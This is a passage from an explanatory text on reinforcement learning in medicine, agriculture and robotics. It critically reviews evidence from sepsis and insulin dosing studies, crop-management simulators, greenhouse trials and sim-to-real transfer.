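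A larger trial provides weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than its size suggests. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses set by a program or by senior specialists. Random assignment prevents hidden confounding because how ill a patient looks cannot affect which group they join. Patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the specialists' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, and its lower end was above the limit of −6 that the researchers had set in advance for "not inferior". Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia. In this trial too, doctors reviewed the program's recommendations, and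 they accepted 98.9% of them.

But that program did not use reinforcement learning. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it with XGBoost, which learned to predict insulin doses from past records rather than search for a sequence of doses with a higher long-term return. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials that includes the trial of this program, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different techniques. A program that imitates doctors is less likely to recommend something they have never tried, so its safety record is weak evidence about the safety of a policy that departs from their practice in search of better results.

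## Sepsis treatment as a test of learned policies

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Treating it is the best-studied medical use of reinforcement learning. It is a harder problem than insulin dosing because a doctor can measure insulin's effect on blood glucose within hours, while a sepsis patient who looks better one day may still die the following week.

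Sepsis often lowers blood pressure so far that the organs no longer receive enough blood. Doctors can raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can lead to organ failure. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can also damage organs, while excess vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about the right doses, so hospital records contain the variety of treatments for similar patients that an offline method needs.

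### How the AI Clinician chose doses

In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London introduced the AI Clinician, a program that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Its algorithm is now dated, but nearly all later sepsis studies kept its four-hour steps, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

The developers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. As *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes, they split each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, with each group serving as a state. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The program received a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days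 and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. The training records covered 13,666 admissions of at most 18 blocks each, which gives an average of at most about 13 blocks per pair. The developers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times to avoid recommending treatments with almost no data. This was a crude safeguard, because if five patients received a treatment and all survived, the true death rate could still be as high as 45%.

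### What the claimed benefit rested on

The developers built 500 versions of the program and kept the one with the highest statistical lower limit on its estimated value. Choosing the best of 500 inflates the estimate, as in the earlier example of the ten pesticides, so they tested the chosen version on separate records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%.

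Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the program's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. But the program had not treated anyone. That claim and the estimated death rates both depended on off-policy evaluation.

Doctors gave roughly the recommended amount of fluid only 36% of the time, so few patients in that evaluation can have received the recommended treatment throughout. The result also depended on how the developers grouped patients when estimating the doctors' behaviour. They tried 500 groupings, and the policy's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in only 66% of them.

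The developers also offered as evidence the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the program's recommendations and rose as the doses moved further away. This is weak evidence that the recommendations were right. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so patients whose doses were far above the recommendation were usually already likely to die.

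In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the program had learned optimal treatment at all. According to Sun and Tang, one objection was that four-hour blocks can miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. The developers published a reply to some of the critics' questions, and several of the developers later checked the program for dangerous recommendations.

### When the future leaks into the past

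In the original study, the developers had already checked for one timing problem. Hospitals file a laboratory result under the time when staff drew the blood, so the program could use results that the doctors had not yet seen. The developers moved the slower laboratory results four hours later in the test data, and the estimated value hardly changed, at 85.1. But they did not shift the blood pressure and heart rate readings.

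Tang and colleagues described a more general problem in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Many researchers summarise a patient's condition over a time window and pair that summary with the treatment given during the same window, so part of the summary describes what happened after the treatment.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 from 9:00 until noon. The average for the window is about 69, so the program's data pair the vasopressor with a pressure of 69, though the doctor was treating a pressure of 50. The treated patients whose average stays near 50 are mostly those for whom the drug failed. The program may therefore learn that vasopressors are useless at very low pressure, when patients need them most.

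At the bedside, the program would also have to choose a dose before the window began, when no summary of that window could exist.

The correction is to pair each window's summary with the treatment in the next window. But Frost and colleagues found in insulin records that this pairing can reverse cause and effect when doctors react within minutes. With four-hour windows, neither pairing describes the decision the doctor made.

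### Shorter steps, weaker tests

Shorter windows reduce both errors. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays, using the shifted pairing throughout. They also converted each policy's doses so that they could test all of them on the same records. Here are the results on one-hour records, where doctors' patients had a survival rate of 94.09%:

| Step used in training | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
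|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% | 94.1–98.0% | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% | 94.0–99.4% | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 91.6–96.4% | 50 |

Across all their tests, Sun and Tang judged the policies with one-hour and two-hour steps the best and most stable. But the evidence that any policy improved on doctors is slim. In the table, only the two-hour policy's interval lies entirely above the doctors' rate, and its lower end is just 0.03 percentage points higher than that rate. The test set contained about 2,760 stays, but each estimate was only as precise as one based on 50 patients or fewer.

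Shorter steps also make a policy harder to test. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions at four-hour intervals and 80 at one-hour intervals, so the policy has four times as many chances to differ from the doctors. On eight-hour records, the same kind of policy had an effective sample of more than 300. A hospital therefore has to choose between describing its decisions more accurately and getting a more precise estimate.

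The ranking also depended on the learning method. These policies all used the same fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour for training and testing. When Sun and Tang trained with a neural network's estimate instead, no step size was consistently best, and one effective sample size fell to about two patients.

### Random doses that beat learned ones

If the evaluation methods worked, a policy that chose doses at random should score badly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, included such policies in more than 17,000 evaluations on the Boston sepsis records. In one set of tests, each four-hour step cost between 0 and 1 point depending on how ill the patient was, and death cost one more point. Scores closer to zero are therefore better, and the doctors' actual score was −4.39:

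| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

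Random dosing scored higher than three of the four learned policies on both measures, and higher than the doctors by weighted importance sampling. Giving everyone the maximum dose ranked second by the doubly robust estimate. Neither result is credible as medical advice, so the estimates are probably wrong.

The two estimators' scores also differ in scale. A score of −0.14 would mean patients were hardly ill at any point in their stay, whereas the recorded patients lost more than four points on average. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions similar to those in the records, scored almost the same as giving no drugs, which a comparison with only other learned policies would not have shown.

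Luo and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms also changed with the reward. They recommend comparing every learned policy with random doses, fixed doses and simple imitation. These comparisons take little effort and can expose a faulty evaluation, though a policy that passes them may still be worse than a doctor.

### A check for four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took a more direct approach. This team, which included some of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors and the program chose them:

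| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Share of these cases in which doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option significantly less often than doctors in the first, second and fourth situations. The difference in the third was not statistically significant.

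Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they set by trial and error. Across 984,269 data points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the original program 20,079. The retrained program still made 18,929. A safety filter could have blocked all four decisions.

But blocking them all might harm some patients. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have done so deliberately. A rule based on two or three measurements cannot distinguish a deliberate choice from an oversight. Central venous pressure, which the team used to recognise too little or too much fluid, is also a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs.

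### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

More recently, Kalimouttou and colleagues studied a narrower question in OVISS, published in *JAMA* in 2025. They examined when to start vasopressin, a second drug that doctors may add when noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough. Earlier randomised trials had not found that vasopressin significantly reduced deaths, but perhaps doctors in those trials started it at the wrong time. This account follows *OVISS*, an appraisal by The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research.

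The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients from California hospitals and validated it on 10,845 patients, including three outside datasets. Every hour, the policy decided only whether to start vasopressin. It started the drug more often than doctors did, and in patients who were less ill:

| When vasopressin started | Policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
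| Organ failure score (0–24, higher is worse) | 7 | 9 |
| Lactate in the blood (higher is worse) | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Time since shock began | 4 hours | 5 hours |

Patients whose doctors happened to start vasopressin when the policy would have done so had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For example, if 30% of the other patients died, this ratio would correspond to a death rate of about 26% among these patients.

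This is an association in past records, because nobody assigned patients at random to follow the policy. The researchers calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of the risks. Here that is √0.81 = 0.90, and its inverse, RR, is 1.11. The standard formula then gives

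E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A hidden factor that made both timely vasopressin and survival 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the entire result. If it made each about 1.27 times as likely, that would be enough for the confidence interval to reach "no effect". The records lacked several things that doctors use when deciding on vasopressin, such as heart ultrasound findings and how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip, and one of these could plausibly have that much influence.

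Another doubt concerns the reward, which gave the policy one point for each hour a patient survived and took away 20 for a death, with bonuses of one to three points for improvements such as lower lactate or a lower organ failure score. The Bottom Line points out that, before bonuses, the policy earned as much for a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours as for one who died there after 44. When the researchers gave all the bonuses equal weight, the method no longer produced a policy that scored better than the doctors. The method could also choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

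The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most results of this kind as hypotheses. OVISS provides a good hypothesis because a trial could randomly assign patients to earlier or later vasopressin without having a computer choose every dose.

### The bedside study

The AI Clinician's developers planned to work towards a large randomised trial in stages. In the first, XP1, off-duty doctors reviewed the program's recommendations for batches of real patient data, so the recommendations did not affect the patients' treatment. The second, XP2, would run the program in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, it would include 64 participants, counting patients and doctors, and test whether using the program this way was feasible.

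XP2's registry entry contains no published findings. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry still lists the study as not yet enrolling. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy from June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and shows that the entry was last updated in February 2023, though the study was due to finish in June 2023. XP2 was an observational study of feasibility, so even a successful result would not have shown whether the program saves lives.

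The plan relied on doctors to recognise bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients and received safe or unsafe recommendations. In a pilot of the cases, doctors agreed with the safety ratings 93% of the time. This suggests that doctors can recognise clear-cut errors, but the researchers had designed the cases to be typical, and a program's worst mistakes may occur in unusual patients.

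### What a proof about a sepsis policy covers

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance from a sample of patients, whereas *formal verification* calculates exact probabilities in a mathematical model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to a public benchmark built from about 17,000 of the Boston records, with 717 states and the same 25 dose combinations.

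In this model, the best possible policy gives a survival rate of 87.5% and the worst gives 63.3%. No policy can prevent every bad event, since at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure whatever doses they receive.

The upper limit is a useful check on more optimistic estimates. Festor and colleagues had estimated the original AI Clinician's value at 99.5. On the scale of −100 to 100 used in 2018, a survival rate of 87.5% would be worth only about 75. The two models differ in some details, but a value of 99.5 would mean almost no deaths in a group of patients of whom 19% actually died within 90 days.

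Gross also trained a neural network that reached the 87.5% limit, then removed its inputs one at a time to see which mattered. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If the previous doctor gave too much fluid, such a policy could repeat the mistake.

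Luo and colleagues had removed this measurement from their data because they considered it part of the action. If the benchmark's states already contain the doses that doctors were choosing, the timing problem Tang and colleagues found may be built into the model, in which case any correct proof about the model would also be affected.

Verification can therefore show that a policy never exceeds a stated risk in the model, and it can reveal odd behaviour hidden by a good average, but it cannot show that the model describes patients accurately. The benchmark's probabilities come from treatment between 2001 and 2012 and may reflect reasons that doctors did not record. Each state also combines patients who differ in ways that could matter. The benchmark's creators say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

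### Hedging in intensive care

The sepsis policies above mostly treat their estimated probabilities as correct. Grand-Clément and colleagues used a robust Markov decision process for the related decision of when to move a hospital patient into intensive care before a sudden decline. In their model, the best policy transfers every patient above a severity threshold, as long as beds are available. The robust policy also uses a threshold, but it transfers patients earlier.

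Suppose a transfer is worthwhile when a patient's chance of a sudden decline exceeds 5%, and the estimated chance from the records is 4% at severity level 6 and 7% at level 7. The standard policy then transfers patients from level 7 upwards. If a 6% chance at level 6 is also consistent with the data, the robust policy transfers those patients too. They are safer if the estimate was too low, but they fill beds that sicker patients may need the next day. A hospital with few spare beds might reasonably prefer to transfer patients only from level 7 upwards.

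Another way to hedge is to identify what to avoid without trying to find the best dose. Fatemi and colleagues (2021), in *Medical dead-ends and learning to identify high-risk states and treatments*, define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They require a policy to avoid a treatment at least as often as it leads to a dead end:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − λ

Here λ is the probability that treatment a in state s leads to a dead end. If a dose leads to a dead end 30% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 70% of the time. This limit is weak for a hospital, where doctors would want a warning at a much lower risk. But the same calculation can be used to warn them, and recognising a dangerous treatment requires less information from the records than ranking all 25 combinations of doses.

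Death may look unavoidable in the records because doctors stopped trying to prevent it. If they usually withdrew treatment from patients in a certain state, the records contain little evidence of what further treatment could have achieved. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but they had to infer who these patients were. They excluded those whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses anyone who never received vasopressors.

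## Learning to manage crops when one trial takes a season

An intensive care unit treats new patients all the time and sees the results within days or months, but a farmer who changes how a field is fertilised must wait until harvest for a single number covering the whole season. A program that makes weekly decisions about winter wheat may make 47 of them before harvest, and that number does not show which ones helped. In *WOFOSTGym*, Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) consider training such a program on real farms infeasible because seasons are too long and experiments can kill crops or degrade the soil.

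Using more fields helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring fields share their weather. If the yields of any two fields have a correlation of ρ, then n fields give as much information about the average yield as this number of independent fields:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between fields, 30 or even 300 fields give only about as much information as two independent ones. Comparing two fertilisers side by side is easier because both get the same rain, but the comparison only shows which one is better in that year's weather.

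A failed experiment can also end the learning if the lost harvest puts the farm out of business. Researchers therefore train crop-management policies almost entirely in simulators.

### How a simulator grows a crop

A crop simulator advances a field one day at a time. It takes the day's sunshine, temperature and rain, updates the water and nitrogen in the soil, and calculates how much the plants grow. Warm weather brings flowering and ripening forward. Irrigation and fertiliser affect the crop by adding water and nitrogen to the soil. In simplified form:

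day's growth = light × share caught by the leaves × efficiency × stress factor

Suppose a square metre receives 10 megajoules of usable light in a day, the leaves catch 80% of it, and the plants make 3 grams of new material per megajoule they catch. A healthy crop then gains 24 grams per square metre, or 240 kg per hectare. The stress factor is 1 for a healthy crop and falls towards 0 as water or nitrogen runs short. A common rule sets it by whichever shortage is worse. If drought has lowered the factor to 0.5, the crop gains only 120 kg per hectare, and extra nitrogen will not help. The smaller plants also catch less light the next day.

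Simulators often leave out pests, diseases and weeds. In such a simulator, pesticide costs money and does nothing, so a program could never learn when to spray.

Other errors are harder to notice. *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models* (Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in LINTUL-3, the wheat model used in the study. The model treats a fixed share of any fertiliser as lost, whatever the weather, and keeps the rest available to the crop all season. A policy could therefore spread the whole year's nitrogen on the first day without penalty, whereas on a real field rain could wash much of it into the groundwater. The researchers deliberately used this shortcut to calculate their benchmarks, but they limited each of the learned policy's weekly doses to 40 kg per hectare, so it could not exploit the flaw in the same way.

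### Three simulators for learning programs

Several research groups have connected crop simulators to the standard software for reinforcement learning:

| | gym-DSSAT | CropGym | WOFOSTGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Maize | Winter wheat in the main example | 23 annual and 2 perennial crops |
| Decisions | Daily fertiliser and water | Weekly fertiliser in the main example | Fertiliser, water, planting and harvest |
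| Weather | Random, based on past records | Past records | Past records |

Perennial crops such as pears make learning even harder because each year's decisions affect harvests for years. In WOFOSTGym, several farms can share the same weather, as neighbouring farms do.

In *Learning Crop Management by Reinforcement*, Gautron, Padrón and colleagues used gym-DSSAT to train a program to manage nitrogen fertiliser. They trained it for a million simulated seasons with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, and then tested it on a thousand new seasons. The program used 28% less nitrogen than an expert's schedule of three fixed doses and produced 6% less grain.

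But about 18 kg of nitrate per hectare washed out of the soil under both policies, so using less fertiliser did not reduce this pollution. The reward was the nitrogen the plants took up minus half the fertiliser applied, with no separate penalty for nitrate that washed out.

A program trained on the same weather every season can memorise it, as the Brute memorised Atari games. According to Balderas, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management*, earlier studies that used deep Q-networks in gym-DSSAT trained them on weather that did not vary randomly. Balderas and colleagues used random weather for both PPO and a deep Q-network. PPO did better at managing fertiliser or water alone, and the deep Q-network did better at managing both together.

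### When the thermometer is wrong

A policy that responds to field conditions depends on the instruments that measure them. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, trained policies to irrigate and fertilise maize in gym-DSSAT, then added errors to the policies' readings without changing the simulated weather.

Yang describes the ordinary PPO policies as saving 29% of water when readings are accurate, although the paper elsewhere credits that figure to earlier work. Temperature errors of ±2 °C cut their economic return by 11.9%, and rainfall errors of ±10% cut it by 7.1%. Errors in soil moisture and sunlight cost less than 1% each. Yang's remedy was to include such errors in training:

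| Readings | Economic score, ordinary policy | Economic score, trained with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,234 | 1,482 |
| Temperature off by ±2 °C | 1,087 (−11.9%) | 1,432 (−3.3%) |
| Rainfall off by ±10% | 1,146 (−7.1%) | 1,457 (−1.7%) |
| Both | 988 (−20.0%) | 1,398 (−5.6%) |

Fixed management, in which the farmer follows a calendar, scored 984. With both kinds of error, the ordinary policy therefore lost almost all its advantage over fixed management.

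Training lasted 2,000 simulated seasons. The readings were accurate for the first 800, the errors grew over the next 400, and they stayed at full strength for the last 800. Yang chose this order because introducing errors from the start sometimes kept the program from reaching a stable policy. The training also focused on temperature and rainfall, where errors do the most damage.

It is unclear how much of the protection comes from training with errors, because the new method also rewarded the program for exploring unfamiliar situations and used a language model to process descriptions of the crop. The paper attributes the same 25.7% improvement in score to the choice of errors in one place and to the exploration method in another. The tests used the same kinds of error as the training, so they do not show how the program would handle a different fault, such as a rain gauge blocked by leaves.

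The new policy also used much more water, 298 litres per square metre compared with 160 for the best earlier method, and produced 968 kg more grain per hectare. At the prices used in the reward, the extra grain was worth about $153 and the extra water cost about $152. In a second location, with a Mediterranean climate, the new policy's economic score was 3.7% below the earlier method's. A farmer with a limited water allowance might reasonably prefer the earlier method in both places.

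Low water use does not prove good irrigation either. *Mimir* (2026), which tests irrigation programs based on language models, points out that a controller can minimise water use by never irrigating, while the crop suffers.

### When a measurement is worth its price

Most crop experiments give the program free readings every day or week. On a real farm, somebody has to walk the field or send soil to a laboratory. A measurement is worth buying only if it could change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the price.

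Suppose fertiliser costs as much as 100 kg of wheat. Fertilising adds 400 kg to the harvest if the soil is poor in nitrogen and nothing if it is rich, and the farmer thinks poor and rich soil are equally likely. Fertilising without a soil test earns 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 100 kg on average. With a test, the farmer fertilises only poor soil and earns an average of 0.5 × (400 − 100) = 150 kg, so the test is worth 50 kg. If the farmer is already 95% sure that the soil is poor, the test is worth only 5 kg.

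Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, let a program make this choice every week while it fertilised simulated Dutch wheat. It always knew the weather and the crop's growth stage. Anything else had a price, in kilograms of wheat per hectare: 5 for leaf area or soil moisture, 20 for soil nitrogen or the nitrogen taken up by the crop, and 25 for the weight of the plants. The researchers also tried other prices:

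| Policy | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, free measurements | 7.86 | 6.92–9.40 |
| Learned, realistic prices | 7.46 | 6.45–9.13 |
| Learned, every measurement costs 60 kg | 6.63 | 0.93–8.94 |
| Fixed schedule, no measurements | 7.30 | 6.55–8.65 |

At realistic prices, the program measured leaf area and soil moisture about five times a year each and almost never bought the expensive readings. It spent the equivalent of about 77 kg of wheat per hectare on measurements. Its median yield was 160 kg per hectare higher than the fixed schedule's, so the net gain was only about 80 kg, or 1%.

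The results without measurements are more worrying. At 60 kg per measurement, the program almost stopped measuring, and the lower end of its interval fell to 0.93 tonnes. A program trained without measurements had the same lower end. The fixed schedule also uses no measurements, but its lower end was 6.55 tonnes. In this experiment, a farmer without measurements would have been much safer following the fixed schedule than a learned policy.

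All the learned policies applied the maximum of 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so the differences came from timing. Fertiliser that the crop does not use can also pollute the surrounding water.

The experiment made measurements look more useful than they are by assuming that they are exact and immediately available, whereas a soil test can take days. But the simulator had no pests or diseases, so it left out one of the main benefits of walking through a field, which is finding unexpected problems.

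### The harm done by learning

A fertiliser trial can hurt farmers before it produces a policy, because some of them have to grow food with the poor options. Gautron, Baudry and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers*, looked for a way to reduce that harm. They simulated 500 maize farmers in southern Mali, 250 to 350 of whom volunteered each year to try one of ten nitrogen practices. The trial ran for 20 seasons, and they repeated it 960 times.

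They judged each harvest by its *yield excess*, in kilograms per hectare:

yield excess = yield − yield without fertiliser − 15 × nitrogen applied

Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa gain about 15 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen on average, so a positive excess means that a practice yielded more grain per kilogram than that. On one soil, for example, 70 kg of nitrogen raised the average yield by about 2,320 kg. Subtracting the 1,050 kg expected at the average rate (15 × 70) leaves an excess of about 1,270 kg.

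The obvious way to run such a trial is to test all ten practices equally for three or five years and then recommend the best. The alternative, a version of the algorithm from the planting-date experiment, moved farmers each year towards practices that had done well in their worst 30% of results. It also gave the most promising practices first to the farmers with the worst results so far.

| Method | Average yield excess in the worst 30% of results, by year four | Accumulated loss per farmer after 20 years |
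|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware learner | 318 kg/ha | 2,400 kg/ha |
| Equal testing for three years | 168 kg/ha | 3,385 kg/ha |
| Equal testing for five years | 74 kg/ha | 3,701 kg/ha |

The last column compares each method with using the best practice for each soil from the beginning, judged by its worst 30% of results.

One practice withheld the main doses of nitrogen unless the maize showed signs of nitrogen shortage. On one soil, the signs seldom became strong enough to trigger those doses, so in most seasons the maize received 15 kg of nitrogen instead of 135 and yielded only about 1,000 kg per hectare. The best practice on that soil averaged 3,339 kg. Equal testing would keep assigning the bad practice to a tenth of the farmers there until the testing period ended, even if the first harvest had already shown its low yield.

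When only the average counted, equal testing for three years did best, and the risk-aware learner did about as well as equal testing for five years. But nobody running a real trial would know beforehand that three years was the right length.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation gave every field its own independent weather. If all the farmers share the same weather, a three-year trial has a 34% chance of including none of the worst 30% of years, and a five-year trial has a 17% chance, however many farmers take part. After a few wet years, the learner could likewise move most farmers to a practice that fails in drought, and in a drought they would all lose their crops together. The simulation also assumed that there were no pests or weeds and that farmers followed their instructions closely.

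### Trials in a real orchard and real greenhouses

The fertiliser, sensor, measurement and Mali experiments all took place in simulators, and tests on living plants are few and small. Solow and colleagues write that real-world agriculture uses reinforcement learning only for crop monitoring and in controlled settings such as greenhouses.

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) tested a learned irrigation policy on six young almond trees for 15 days. With one decision a night, learning in the orchard would have taken an estimated 384 years, so the policy trained in a simulator based on two months of soil readings and ten years of weather. In the trial, it used up to 9.52% less water than a common method that replaces the water lost since the last irrigation.

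Before each irrigation, a safety filter predicted the next day's soil moisture and automatically overrode the policy with the common method if the soil would become too dry. But the filter used the same soil model as the training simulator, so an error in that model could affect both the policy and the filter. The filter's formula, as Ding writes it, also adds up the predicted shortages for all the trees, so extra water at one tree could hide a dangerous shortage at another.

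Ding reports no harm to the trees. But 15 days is too short to show an effect on the harvest, and six trees in raised beds are much more alike than the trees in a large orchard.

In *iGrow*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2021) controlled temperature, carbon dioxide, light and irrigation for tomatoes in real greenhouses. Their system achieved 10.15% higher yield and 92.70% higher profit than experienced growers. Profit can rise much faster than yield when margins are thin. If growers keep $11 of every $100 in sales, selling 10% more tomatoes at the same price and total cost raises their profit to $21, while selling 10% fewer cuts it to $1.

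The trial is only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning. The team trained a neural network to simulate the greenhouse and updated it with new measurements during the season, but then searched for good control plans with a heuristic algorithm instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. The result supports correcting a model while the crop is growing, which is easier in a greenhouse because it has more sensors and protects the crop from the weather.

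*Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) describes a program that placed second among 46 groups in the machine-learning part of the third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, an international competition. The lettuces in that part were simulated, so no team could lose a real crop. The ranking did reward some ability to adapt, because the organisers provided four simulators with different weather, greenhouses and lettuce varieties.

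Comparisons with real growers can be misleading too. *Mimir* runs the growers' recorded irrigation decisions through the same simulator as the program's, and states that this is not a comparison with the yields the growers actually obtained. A grower may have watered more because of a problem the simulator leaves out, and the simulator would count that water as waste.

A high simulated profit also reveals little about how a program achieved it. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) argues that growers need to know how a controller used the heating, vents and screens, since each can fail in its own way. For example, a controller might save heat by keeping the vents closed, which could cause mould in a real greenhouse but not in a simulator that doesn't model disease.

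Researchers are trying to make greenhouse control policies less dependent on one exact model. Van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, trained controllers in a greenhouse simulator with uncertain settings. *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (2021) discards some of the highest-reward training examples so that the program learns more from low-reward ones. These methods still need testing on real crops.

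### A climate outside the training data

Climate change adds model error to any policy trained on old weather records. Kallenberg and colleagues imitated such a change by training a fertiliser policy on Dutch weather and testing it on weather from a French location that was 0.6 °C warmer, with about 9% less rain. In years with enough rain, the policy stayed close to a benchmark that knew the whole season's weather in advance, but in dry years it applied too much nitrogen.

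The policy seems to have learned that crops need less fertiliser when there is less rain, but not that they may need none in a severe drought. In two of the 16 Dutch test years, the best amount was already zero, and the policy fertilised anyway. This weakness mattered much more in France, where the averages were only modestly different but lack of rain limited yields in six test years. The policy's overall score was still comparable to that of a fixed schedule, which also fertilised too much in dry years.

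Gautron and colleagues suggest that, as the climate changes, the learner in their Mali study could use only results from recent years. It would then have to keep retesting practices that had done badly before, in case they suited the new climate, and some farmers would risk poor harvests in those tests. A shorter record also tends to contain fewer disasters. A ten-year window has about a 60% chance of containing no one-in-twenty-year drought.

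Simulators can supply the missing droughts. Kallenberg and colleagues suggest training on more dry years and using several different crop models, so that a policy does not rely on one model's errors. Somebody still has to decide how many dry years to add, and too many could produce a policy that makes poor use of good seasons. If all the crop models leave out pests, adding more of them cannot prepare a policy for a pest that arrives with warmer winters.

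## Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot

A walking robot that places a foot badly falls within a second or two, so it could learn by trial and error much faster than is possible in farming, where the results of a decision take months to appear. But learning to walk takes an enormous number of falls, and each fall on a physical robot can break the machine or hurt somebody, so engineers train walking policies mostly in simulators. These policies often perform worse on the physical robot, a loss called the *sim-to-real gap*.

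### Where the gap comes from

| Source | Physical reason | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | Grip varies with water, dirt and material, and the load on a foot jumps within milliseconds of touching the ground | A foot slips or bounces |
| Motor lag | Current takes time to build up, gears have some play, and a hot motor delivers less force | A leg arrives late or stops short |
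| Sensor delay and error | Measuring and processing take time, and small errors accumulate | The policy reacts to where the robot was a moment ago |
| Wear and new parts | Gears loosen, feet lose their tread, and a replacement battery may weigh more | A policy that worked last year fails |
| People and objects | The simulator contains only what somebody put into it | The robot meets a situation it never trained for |

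Small differences in these properties can determine whether a robot stays upright. A 50 kg robot presses on the floor with about 490 newtons (N). If the coefficient of friction is 0.8, its feet can push sideways with up to 392 N before they slip, but on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is 147 N. A robot whose policy learned to push off with 250 N would keep its footing on the higher-friction floor but slip on the wet one.

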